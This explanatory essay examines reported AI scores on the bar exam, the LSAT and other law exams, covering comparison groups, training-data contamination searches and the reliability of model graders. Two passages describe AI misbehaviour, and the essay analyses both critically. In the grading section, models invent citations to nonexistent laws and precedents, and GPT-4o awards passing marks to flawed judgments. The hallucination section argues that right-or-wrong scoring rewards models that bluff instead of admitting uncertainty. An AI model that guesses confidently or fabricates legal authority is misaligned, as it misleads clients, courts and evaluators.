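OpenAI's phrase "test takers" most naturally means everyone who takes the exam. Counting both sittings would put 298 between its February and July percentiles, probably in the 70s, because far more people take the exam in July. A company that wants to compare its model with a typical law graduate should use first-timers, and one that wants to compare it with lawyers should use people who passed. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) reported that Martínez made the same recommendation at a New York State Bar Association course.

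Comparing GPT-4 with February test takers, most of whom failed the previous exam, suits hardly any claim a company would want to make. A repeat candidate could use the comparison to see how GPT-4 does against the other test takers, but it is no use to someone deciding whether to trust GPT-4 with legal work.

The 45th percentile places GPT-4 among candidates who passed the exam, but does not measure its ability against that of practicing lawyers. Those candidates had just finished months of study for this particular exam. A lawyer with twenty years' experience in tax might do worse on it than they did but would still be far better at tax work.

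Martínez also doubts that high percentiles on the bar exam mean much for people. A candidate gains nothing professionally from scoring 330 instead of 280, whereas a higher LSAT score can get an applicant into a better law school. Martínez compared the bar exam to a military fitness test that requires a 7-minute mile, where recruits might not train to run much faster even if they could. If candidates stop studying once they expect to pass, their scores understate what they could do, and GPT-4's rank overstates how well it compares with them.

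This is a sensible point, but candidates have some reason to aim well above the pass mark. They can't know in advance how many right answers they will need, and failing is expensive. Nobody seems to have measured how much harder they would work if their rank mattered.

### How the claim and the correction spread

The 90th-percentile claim spread immediately. Martínez lists a Forbes article from launch day with the headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". LawNext put the top 10% in its headline, and Stanford Law School repeated the 90th percentile as fact in April. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* was more careful and attributed the figure to Katz and Bommarito. None of the four mentioned that the comparison was with February candidates, a detail that the draft's footnote had left out.

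The universities involved reported different percentiles. Illinois Tech announced that GPT-4 had scored 75% on the bar exam, "good enough to place in the 90th percentile". The 75% was its accuracy on the MBE, so the sentence combined a result for one half of the exam with a percentile for the whole. Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, where Katz and Bommarito also had positions, published nearly the same sentence in *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper*, but with "top 15%" in place of the 90th percentile and no source for the difference. The top 15% is close to GPT-4's rank on the MBE among July candidates, so it would at least refer to the same half of the exam as the 75%.

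Martínez posted the critique on May 18, 2023, and Reuters covered it within two weeks, including a response from the original researchers. Wider coverage came only after a journal published the critique on March 30, 2024. By then, lawyers and journalists had been repeating the original figure for a year.

Some later coverage introduced new mistakes. Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* reported that Martínez had replicated a multiple-choice score of 297, which is impossible on a section worth 200 points. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* credited Martínez with replicating the full 297, though he replicated only the multiple-choice half. It also said that the paper had not reported a percentile and that OpenAI might have inferred one itself, apparently missing the footnote in Katz and colleagues' draft.

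The headlines also tended to overcorrect. Fast Company asked whether GPT-4 had really passed, though Martínez did not seriously dispute that it had. Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) said that attempts to replicate the claim had produced less impressive results, although the one attempt to rerun the test produced almost exactly the same score. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* was closer to the evidence. Its headline added that GPT-4 "didn't even break the 70th percentile", which is about right for July candidates.

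OpenAI does not appear to have changed its wording. When it revised its technical report in March 2024, ten months after Martínez posted the critique, it kept "around the top 10% of test takers" in the abstract and "~90th" in the table, and still gave no source for the percentile. Adding that the test takers were February candidates would have made the claim accurate. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters in 2023 or to Fast Company in 2024, and it declined to comment to Tech Brew in 2024.

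## GPT-4's LSAT score and exam questions in the training data

OpenAI reported that the version of GPT-4 that could take in images scored 163 on the LSAT, at about the 88th percentile. The text-only version scored 161 (about the 83rd), and GPT-3.5 scored 149 (about the 40th). Fortune (2023) repeated the 88th percentile figure the same day. The comparison group is less of a problem here than for the bar exam, because LSAC publishes percentiles based on everyone who takes the test. The main reason to doubt the score is that OpenAI found text from 39% of the questions in GPT-4's training data.

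### Where the 163 came from

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the LSAT without the outside researchers who ran the bar exam. For its exams, it used either the most recent publicly available official past papers or practice exams from study material it bought, published in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't say which LSAT it used. Even a recent practice book may contain old questions, since these books often reprint past exams.

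OpenAI obtained the multiple-choice exams in pairs, tested its prompts on one exam in each pair, and ran GPT-4 once on the other for the final score. The prompt started with questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct answer. GPT-4 then explained its reasoning on each new question and chose an answer. It got 76 of 100 LSAT questions right.

Luck affects the score from a single run. A test taker with a 76% chance on every question will typically get about four more or four fewer than 76 right, a difference of roughly three points on the LSAT scale. The two-point gap between the image and text-only versions could easily be due to chance, especially as LSAT questions are almost entirely text. OpenAI explains how it converted right answers into scores for several other exams, but not for the LSAT, and it cites no source for its LSAT percentiles.

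GPT-3.5's LSAT score of 149 was slightly lower than that of an earlier system. *From LSAT* (2021) describes a specialized system that answered 56.8% of LSAT questions correctly. Its developers converted this to a score of 151, about the median for real candidates. They published the paper in August 2021, so researchers were already working with LSAT questions before September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ends.

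### How OpenAI searched the training data

OpenAI used the same procedure for every exam:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from each question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Search the training data for the strings. If any of the three turns up, count the question as contaminated.
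4. Drop the contaminated questions and work out a new score from the rest.

Take this invented question:

> Every bakery on Elm Street opens before seven. Marta's shop opens at eight. Which one of the following can be properly inferred?

The answer is that Marta's shop is not a bakery on Elm Street. Without spaces and symbols, the first 50 characters are "EverybakeryonElmStreetopensbeforesevenMartasshopop". Suppose that a tutoring website had posted the question with a semicolon after "seven" and a line break after "shop". Step 1 removes these differences, so the strings match and OpenAI flags the question. But suppose the website had posted this instead:

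> All the cafés on Oak Road are open by six. Dev's place doesn't open until nine. What must be true?

Anyone who had studied the second question would find the first one easy, and the same may be true of a model. But the two questions share no 50-character string, so the search does not match them.

Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* raises a different objection. A long bar exam question can contain 1,500 different 50-character strings, and OpenAI looked for only three of them. How much this matters depends on how much of the question is in the training data. If a fraction f of its strings are there, the chance of finding at least one with three random picks is about

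P = 1 − (1 − f)³.

P is 100% for a complete copy, about 88% if half the strings are present, and 27% if a tenth are. Checking three strings therefore finds complete copies but usually misses short quotations.

The search can also flag questions that GPT-4 never saw. Many LSAT questions use a stock phrase such as "Which one of the following most accurately expresses the main point of the passage?", which is 69 characters long without its spaces. A string taken from inside that phrase would match almost any website about the LSAT. OpenAI acknowledged that its method could produce both false positives and false negatives. It left the answers, and sometimes the answer options, out of the search. It also did not check the data it used to fine-tune GPT-4 on human feedback, which it argued was too small to be likely to contain any particular question.

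### Why the score rose without the flagged questions

GPT-4 did much worse on LSAT questions it had seen in training than on the others, although one would expect the opposite. OpenAI published percentages, from which the number of right answers can be calculated.

| LSAT questions | Number | GPT-4 got right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 39 | 25 | 64.1% |
| Not flagged | 61 | 51 | 83.6% |
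| All | 100 | 76 | 76.0% |

OpenAI extrapolated a full-test score of 169, at about the 97th percentile, from the 61 unflagged questions. The text-only version's score rose from 161 to 167. OpenAI's policy was to report the lower score for each version, so it published 163 and 161.

OpenAI's table understates this odd result. It lists a "degradation" of 10% for the LSAT, which the caption defines as the difference between the unflagged and flagged questions, but that difference is 19.5 percentage points. The 10% is the increase from 76.0 to 83.6, divided by 76.0.

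The flagged questions may just have been harder, as Kaitchup suggests. If so, human candidates would also have done worse on those 39 questions, as would models that had never seen them. LSAC could check this if it knew which questions they were. If the flagged questions were harder, the 169 would also be too high, because converting right answers to an LSAT score depends on the difficulty of the whole test, and no candidate has taken an LSAT with 39 questions removed.

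Reading passages adapted from published articles could explain why so many questions were flagged. Several LSAT questions share one passage, and OpenAI's search covered a question's accompanying text as well as the question. If the training data contained the magazine article a passage was adapted from, OpenAI could have flagged every question about that passage, even if none of the questions had ever appeared online. The flagged questions would then come in groups, and GPT-4 would have had little advantage on them. That would explain why GPT-4 did no better on the flagged questions, but not why it did worse, unless those passages were also difficult.

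The gap could also be due to chance. If the flagged and unflagged questions were equally hard for GPT-4, a gap at least this large would still occur about 3% to 5% of the time. OpenAI's table allows more than 30 such comparisons, so one or two gaps of this size would not be surprising. If the gap is due to chance, it should disappear on another LSAT. The other exams show no consistent pattern. GPT-4 also did worse on the flagged questions in the GRE's math section (71% against 88%), but it did better on them in the multiple-choice part of the English literature exam (76% against 60%). On the largest set, 1,080 medical questions, the difference was only two points.

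The worrying explanation is that some of the 61 unflagged questions were in the training data in reworded form and the search missed them. GPT-4 would then have seen questions from both groups in training, and it would do worse on a newly written LSAT than its 83.6% suggests. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out. A mixture of harder questions, shared passages and luck seems enough to explain the gap, but that wouldn't show that GPT-4 scored 163 without relying on memorized questions. OpenAI could have settled much of this by testing GPT-4 on an LSAT first released after September 2021.

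### Whether GPT-4 had seen the bar exam questions

OpenAI reported 0% contamination for the bar exam. Its table gives the number of questions as 400, which is the maximum score, and Kaitchup repeats the mistake. But Katz and colleagues report that OpenAI checked each question they used.

The publication dates are better evidence than the search. The essays and drafting tasks came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff. The multiple-choice questions came from an NCBE practice exam. For *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) licensed a set of 200 questions from the tutoring company JD Advising and identified it as the set Katz and colleagues had used. JD Advising's *200 MBE Question Exam 2022* dates NCBE's release of the set to the end of 2021. In its announcement of December 1, 2021, NCBE promised "all new content candidates have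 not seen in other study aids".

NCBE released the questions more than two months after the cutoff, and only to paying customers. Some doubt remains because OpenAI notes that GPT-4's training data included a small amount of later material. The multiple-choice questions had also appeared in real bar exams before their release, so former candidates could have described them online from memory, in words that OpenAI's search would miss. Martínez's rerun of the multiple-choice half doesn't rule out memorization, since a model that had memorized the answers would get the same score again. Still, scattered recollections seem unlikely to account for a score of 75.7% on 200 questions. Memorization is a much more serious concern for the LSAT score than for the bar exam pass.

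### The Codeforces date test

The best-known argument that GPT-4 had memorized test questions is in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). Its evidence comes from Codeforces, a programming contest site that dates its problems, so a tester can compare results on problems from before and after the training cutoff. Horace He had pointed out that GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both, the chance that all ten of its successes would have been on old problems is 1 in 184,756.

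Narayanan and Kapoor then found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before September 5, 2021, but none from after September 12. A gradual change in difficulty could hardly explain such a sudden drop. When they gave GPT-4 only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from its training data.

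Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that questions in the training data did not inflate OpenAI's published Codeforces rating, because OpenAI had used recent contests. They argue that other exams were probably affected, as old programming problems were, because OpenAI took most of those exams from public material. They also called OpenAI's search for copies of exam questions in the training data "superficial and sloppy", because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed.

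The evidence that GPT-4 memorized programming problems is strong, but it may not apply to law. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the other exams' questions by date, so they could not repeat the experiment on them. In a footnote, they made an exception for the bar exam, guessing that the researchers had created a new one. The researchers had not quite done that, but the questions were newly released, so the bar exam serves as a rough date test. GPT-4 comfortably beat the average human candidate on these legal questions, which were published after the cutoff, whereas its performance on new programming problems fell to zero.

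Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. Training on any of them could therefore make a model look more useful than it is, even if every question on the test were new.

### Reworded copies

Later research supports much of this criticism. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that a company can delete every exact copy of a question and still leave paraphrases, parts of solutions and online discussions of it in the training data. Outsiders can't count such traces in GPT-4's training data because OpenAI has not published it.

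Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded copies of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and found the training texts closest to each test question. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question. By this standard, 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked had at least one reworded copy in the data, as did every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The true number of copies is probably higher, because the researchers searched only 1% of the data from the main phase of training and the judging model missed some copies that people had identified.

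They then tried OpenAI's 50-character search on the copies they had found. It caught 6.5% of the Codeforces copies and 0.3% of the MBPP copies, which was still the best result of the seven methods they tried. The procedure Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.5 caught 0.8% and 0.04%. The test is somewhat unfair to all of these methods, since Olmo's developers had already filtered the data and may have removed the copies that were easiest to find. But the results suggest that OpenAI's search was no less thorough than usual industry practice.

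Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended embeddings as a more reliable method. One of the seven methods used them with a fixed similarity cutoff and caught only 0.2% of the MBPP copies. Embeddings worked for Spiesberger and colleagues, who used them to narrow the search before a second model judged each pair. Even among the closest pairs, between 15% and 40% were not copies.

The researchers also measured how much reworded copies raise scores. They split 250 puzzles from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves and wrote four reworded copies of each puzzle in one half. They mixed these 500 copies into 10,000 training examples, so that each copied puzzle had about as many copies as they had estimated for a typical MBPP problem in Olmo's data. Then they compared models trained on this mix with models trained on clean data.

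| Model | Gain on puzzles with copies | Gain on the other puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The last column matters most because the models had seen no copies of those puzzles during this training. They had apparently learned something about MuSR puzzles in general. Part of Olmo's gain is misleading because the Olmo model trained on clean data got worse during the experiment, but the two Qwen models don't have this problem.

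This undermines the reasoning behind OpenAI's conclusion that contamination had little effect. OpenAI compared GPT-4's accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions and found mostly small differences, in both directions. In another of the MuSR experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on exact copies of half the puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on that half and to 87% on the other. Someone who compared only the two halves would find a gap of about one point and might conclude that the copies had no effect, even though they raised accuracy by more than 20 points on both.

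The effect is not always this large. On a set of logic puzzles called ZebraLogic, reworded copies barely helped, and one way of rewording them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. None of these experiments used legal questions or a model as large as GPT-4, so we can't use them to work out how many points to subtract from its LSAT score of 163.

Fernandes and colleagues provide some evidence from the bar exam, although they were not studying contamination. They collected 1,514 old multiple-choice questions from online study materials, checked that none were in the 200-question test set, and trained two small models on them. After training on 20 questions in each of seven subjects, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose from 36% to 53%. Much of this gain came from learning the required answer format, since 30% of the model's responses were malformed before training. If the researchers counted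 those as wrong, as they seem to have done, the model got about half of its properly formatted answers right before training and at most 55% afterward. Training on old bar questions therefore seems to have taught this model little law, though a much larger model trained on far more text could have gained more.

Human candidates practice on old exams too, so training a model on the LSAT's usual patterns is not necessarily cheating. The benefit of that practice should carry over to the next LSAT, so the score can still help predict how the model will do on it, but the score is misleading as a measure of general reasoning.

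### Newer models on a new LSAT

Narayanan and Kapoor could not run a date test on exams other than coding, but the LSAT allows one because LSAC publishes a past test every year. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used the April 2025 test, which came out after every model's stated training cutoff, and compared the results with those on ten older tests that could have been in the models' training data. The six strongest models all write out their reasoning before answering.

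| Model | April 2025 test (77 questions) | Older tests (1,037 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered every question correctly. GPT-5 missed one, which still converts to the maximum score of 180. Whether or not exam questions in the training data helped GPT-4 score 163 in 2023, models from 2025 could get nearly everything right on a test they had almost certainly not seen. The test had dropped logic games in the meantime, but that can hardly account for a difference this large.

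Ku takes the similar scores on old and new tests as evidence that the models were reasoning rather than remembering. GPT-5's results with shuffled answer choices support this. Its accuracy on the older tests fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%, while a model that had memorized the right letters would have done much worse.

The comparison is limited because the scores are so close to the maximum. A model that can get 97% by reasoning can gain at most three percentage points from memory. The comparison also can't detect a general practice effect like the one Spiesberger and colleagues found, because that would raise scores on both old and new LSATs.

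Ku's results include a slightly better test of memorization. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 can answer without first writing out their reasoning, which makes any effect of memorization easier to see. This way, GPT-5 got 95.5% on the older tests and 93.5% on the new one, while Claude got 95.4% and 90.9%. Both models did worse on the new test, as they would if they had memorized older questions. But Claude's gap amounts to only three or four questions on the new test, and GPT-5's to one or two, so both could easily be due to chance. Testers will need several more new LSATs to find out, and LSAC releases only one a year.

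## Law exam results of newer models and how stable they are

Newer models get nearly every LSAT question right, so multiple-choice exams no longer show much difference among the best ones. Written exams still can, but their results conflict. OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s at an American law school but averaged about 30 out of 100 on Japanese bar exam essays. The gap probably comes partly from differences between the two legal systems, and partly from who graded the answers and what the graders compared them with.

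### The Maryland law school exams

In spring 2025, seven professors at the University of Maryland's law school gave their final exams to o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They graded it on the same curve as their students, so each grade reflects how o3 did relative to the class. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) lists three A+s, an A, an A-minus, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between B+ and D.

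The professors could explain two of the low grades. The B was in administrative law, where o3 did not account for the Supreme Court's decision overruling *Chevron*, a key precedent, because that decision was missing from its training data. One of the B+s was in secured transactions, the law of loans backed by collateral, where the professors forgot to give o3 a key part of the instructions. Only the missing instructions are a good excuse, because a lawyer who used o3 without a search tool would have received the same outdated law.

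On another exam, the professors gave o3 all 70,000 words of the class notes, and it did slightly worse. They suggest that long inputs can degrade a model's performance, but they ran only one trial.

Grading on the students' curve avoids a weakness of the 2023 bar exam study, whose graders had no answers from human candidates in the same sitting to mark alongside GPT-4's. But the Maryland grading was not truly blind. For the next round, the professors planned to have the registrar paste the model's answers into the normal exam software, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, and see whether they could tell which answers were the model's.

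In spring 2026 the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, using a new "xhigh" setting that gives the model more computing time to reason. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists the grades as two A+s, three As, another "two As" (presumably A-minuses) and a B+. The professors called this good but far short of superhuman, and said that GPT-5.5 had arguably done worse than o3. They suggested that models' scores on legal tests may be plateauing, but warned that the result might be noise in a small sample.

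The warning about noise deserves more weight than the suggestion of a plateau. On the common American scale, where an A+ counts 4.33, an A 4.0 and an A-minus 3.67, GPT-5.5 averaged 3.92 and o3 averaged 3.79. GPT-5.5 ranks below o3 only if one counts the number of A+ grades, or leaves out the two exams on which the professors excused o3, which raises o3's average to 4.00. With eight exams a year, these differences amount to a few grade steps in total. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* quoted the sentence about a plateau but not the one about noise.

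Grading on a curve also makes progress at the top hard to detect, because an answer far better than the best student's still gets only an A+. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 scored below an A+ on six of the eight exams. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the Maryland grades don't show how those would do.

A blinded comparison makes the high grades more believable. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas et al., 2026), sixteen American law professors wrote 40 typical questions for a contracts course, answered them, and judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers. The models' answers won about 75% of the comparisons with other professors' answers. These were short tutoring answers, which are easier to write than an exam essay, but the models' reputation could not have influenced the judges.

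### Bar exam essays in Japan and Thailand

The Japanese bar exam has a multiple-choice part and a written part. In one written question, a trader agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms for 500,000 yen. Several more events follow, and the candidate has to decide whether the seller can still demand payment. The facts and the question take up 700 to 800 words in English translation, and the candidate has to find the legal issues, which the question does not list.

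Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave three models 21 open-ended questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams, covering the seven compulsory subjects. Each model answered every question three times: once with the question alone, once with sample questions and answers added, and once with the relevant statutes as well. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers, giving each a score out of 100.

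| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |

The average score was 25.6, barely above the 25 points below which a real candidate fails outright. The experts rated none of the answers "excellent", 10 "good", 17 "adequate" and 162 "poor". With sample answers, the models stopped writing in fragments and bullet points, which many markers had complained about. The samples did much less to fix the more serious fault, a failure to apply the law to the particular facts, which markers mentioned in about a third of their comments with or without samples.

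o3's high grades in Maryland and low marks in Japan are not directly comparable. The Japanese markers were given no human answers to mark, and Choi and colleagues warn against comparing their marks with real candidates' scores because they could not reproduce the official marking. Each subject had only one marker, so a low mark could reflect a weak answer or a strict marker. Given only the question, o3 averaged 51 in constitutional law and 11 in civil law, and some of that gap may be due to the markers. Choi and colleagues also left o3 at its default, medium level of reasoning, while the Maryland professors had set it to high.

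The study, published in April 2026, also tested old models, including Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released more than two years earlier. It is good evidence that success on American exams did not automatically carry over to another country's law, but weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under stricter conditions. Three examiners wrote new questions in the style of the Thai bar exam, so no model could have seen them in training. Eight models answered the questions, as did 42 law students and practitioners preparing for the real exam. The researchers had the models' answers copied into the same booklets the humans used, then shuffled the booklets before marking. The examiners didn't know that any of the candidates were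 models.

Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one point below the best human. GPT-5.4 Pro got 16, and the other five models got between 8 and 12. At the usual pass mark of 15, three of the eight models passed, compared with 15 of the 42 humans. The models averaged 13.1 and the humans 12.0.

This is probably the most trustworthy of the written results, because the questions were new, the marking was blind and the models competed directly with people. Its weakness is that each model answered only three questions, once each, so a single answer could change a total considerably. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 7 on two questions but only 2 on the other, which depended on the difference between how partners run a business among themselves and what they owe to outsiders. Gemini scored 9 on that question. Candidates in a real session of the Thai exam answer ten questions, so one bad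 answer matters less.

### Models as graders

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so many researchers have a second model mark the exam answers, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The score may then depend on both models, and the second can make mistakes that readers can't detect from the score.

The worst case on record comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. To join it, lawyers take a 50-question multiple-choice test and write a judgment on an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam shortly after human candidates sat it, with the same time limits and no second tries. The models could search a database of statutes, commentary and earlier rulings. The official committee marked their judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then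 marked the same judgments, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed when the committee graded them and passed easily when GPT-4o did. The graders disagreed most over the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every model 0 out of 30 points and GPT-4o gave every model 28. The committee found citations of articles that do not exist and, in GPT-4.1's judgment, a legal problem that was not in the case. The two graders gave similar scores for style and language. One committee member said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and GPT-4o seems to have graded it on its appearance.

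Karp and colleagues built their search system using multiple-choice questions from earlier years. GPT-4.1 scored 88% on those questions but 74% on the multiple-choice part of the 2025 exam. The committee said the questions differed in difficulty. Some of the drop may also have come from fitting the system to old exams.

Supporters of model grading often cite correlation, which measures whether two graders rank answers in a similar order, with similar relative gaps between them. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* reports that Eric Posner, who teaches there, found a very high correlation between his grades and ChatGPT's on a contracts exam. Posner and professors from other schools then ran a larger study of exams in four subjects, where the correlation reached as high as 0.93 with a detailed rubric (1 is perfect).

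A high correlation between two graders' marks is useful for ranking students, but it doesn't establish that a model passed. If one grader gave every answer 40 points more than another did, their marks would still correlate perfectly. In the Polish case, GPT-4o's marks were 51 to 77 points higher than the committee's, yet the correlation between them was about 0.8. Three essays are far too few for a correlation to mean much, but they show that it can be high even when the verdict on every candidate is wrong.

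In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) reported that the best models beat Taiwan's threshold for becoming a lawyer, which 11% of candidates reach, but missed the threshold for judges and prosecutors, which only 1% to 2% reach. The essays were graded by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also took the exam. To limit favoritism, Chen and colleagues averaged the two graders' marks and had them check each answer against separate points in the official rubric instead of giving one overall mark. Checking separate points should also make it harder for an answer to gain legal credit through good style. Human examiners still need to confirm the claim that a model would pass, because passing depends on the marks themselves and not just on how the models rank.

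Human marks also vary. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews a century of research on this variation, starting with studies from 1912 and 1913 in which teachers grading identical exams gave marks dozens of points apart. It also notes that in a British clinical exam for physicians, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one pass or fail decision in 25.

The Thai researchers compared people and models as graders directly. Their three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers with the same question, model answer and official grading rules in front of them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

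α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed among the graders and D_e is the disagreement one would expect by chance. Full agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. The human examiners reached 0.36, while the three models that the researchers studied most closely reached 0.77.

Nearly all of that difference came from three answers to one question. Each had the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive section of the code, and the rules do not specify how to mark such an answer.

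| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A was the only examiner who treated the omission as fatal. Without these three answers, alpha is similar for the examiners (0.73) and the models (0.79). Of the 26 models, 22 were on or near the lenient side, and none consistently marked as strictly as Examiner A. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close, giving the three answers 5.5, 1 and 0.5.

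The models mostly shared one reading of an ambiguous rule, so their higher agreement doesn't mean that they were more accurate. A real examiner who took the strict view would have given a candidate between 3.5 and 6 fewer points per answer than the models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that researchers who choose a model grader because it agrees with most human graders will filter out the minority view without noticing.

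Model graders did much better in the Thai study than in the Polish one. The three main models in the Thai study gave average marks between 5.9 and 6.2 out of 10, close to the two lenient examiners' 6.3. These models were newer than GPT-4o, which may explain most of the improvement. The samples, 15 Thai answers and three Polish ones, are too small to establish how far people should trust model graders in general.

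### Why a high score can go with confident errors

The American MBE gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A candidate who doesn't know an answer should therefore guess, because a random choice among four options earns 0.25 of a mark on average. If two candidates each know 120 of the 200 answers, the one who leaves the rest blank scores 120, while the one who guesses scores about 140 and gets about 60 wrong. A client would probably prefer the first candidate, who recognizes which questions they can't answer.

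A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c marks and the candidate has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so it pays only when

p > c / (1 + c).

With no penalty for wrong answers, a candidate should always answer. With a penalty of a third of a mark, a random guess among four options gains nothing on average, and with a penalty of three marks, a candidate should answer only when more than 75% sure. A lawyer citing a case to a court is in a situation closer to the three-mark penalty, since an invented case does far more harm than a missing one.

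Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring helps to explain why models make things up. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In the paper's example, an open model was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three tries.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and they prove a relationship that is roughly

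(rate of false output) ≥ 2 × (rate of error in telling true from false).

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model trained on too little data about them can't distinguish a true date from a false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the data contain no errors.

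The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. If Model A signals when it is uncertain and never invents anything, and Model B is the same except that it always guesses, B scores higher under right-or-wrong scoring. Developers compete on tests that mostly use such scoring, so they have a reason to build B. People face the same incentive in exams, but learn elsewhere that bluffing can have bad consequences. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing, and that the scoring of the main tests should change.

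This account of the incentive is convincing, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in real products comes from the scoring. A test that lets a model decline to answer can at least show how often it guesses instead.

The guessing rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 50% would not mean that half of all its answers were false. A model that misses 20 questions in 100 and guesses on half of them gives 10 false answers, as does a model that misses 50 and guesses on a fifth. A buyer needs both the guessing rate and the share of questions missed. A bar exam score provides neither, since it combines knowledge with lucky guesses.

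Markers of essay exams could penalize invented law more severely, but they don't always. Choi and colleagues had a law graduate check every law and precedent that the models mentioned in their Japanese answers. Of the 2,575 mentions of laws, 15% were false, as were 67% of the 441 mentions of precedents. Given only the questions, o3 made 236 false references in 21 answers, while GPT-4o made 12 in total. Yet o3 scored almost twice as high, so anyone choosing between the two by exam marks would have chosen the model that invented more. o3 also cited far more law overall, and the markers presumably gave it credit for better analysis.

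Supplying the relevant statutes lowered the share of false references from 31% to 23% for o3 and from 18% to 5% for Claude 3 Opus, compared with giving the models sample answers alone.

### Right once and right every time

Average scores on law exams are fairly stable, though a model's individual answers can change from one try to the next. GPT-4's average on the MBE hardly changed when Martínez reran the test, and Ku found that changing the prompt or sampling several answers made no meaningful difference to reasoning models' accuracy on the LSAT.

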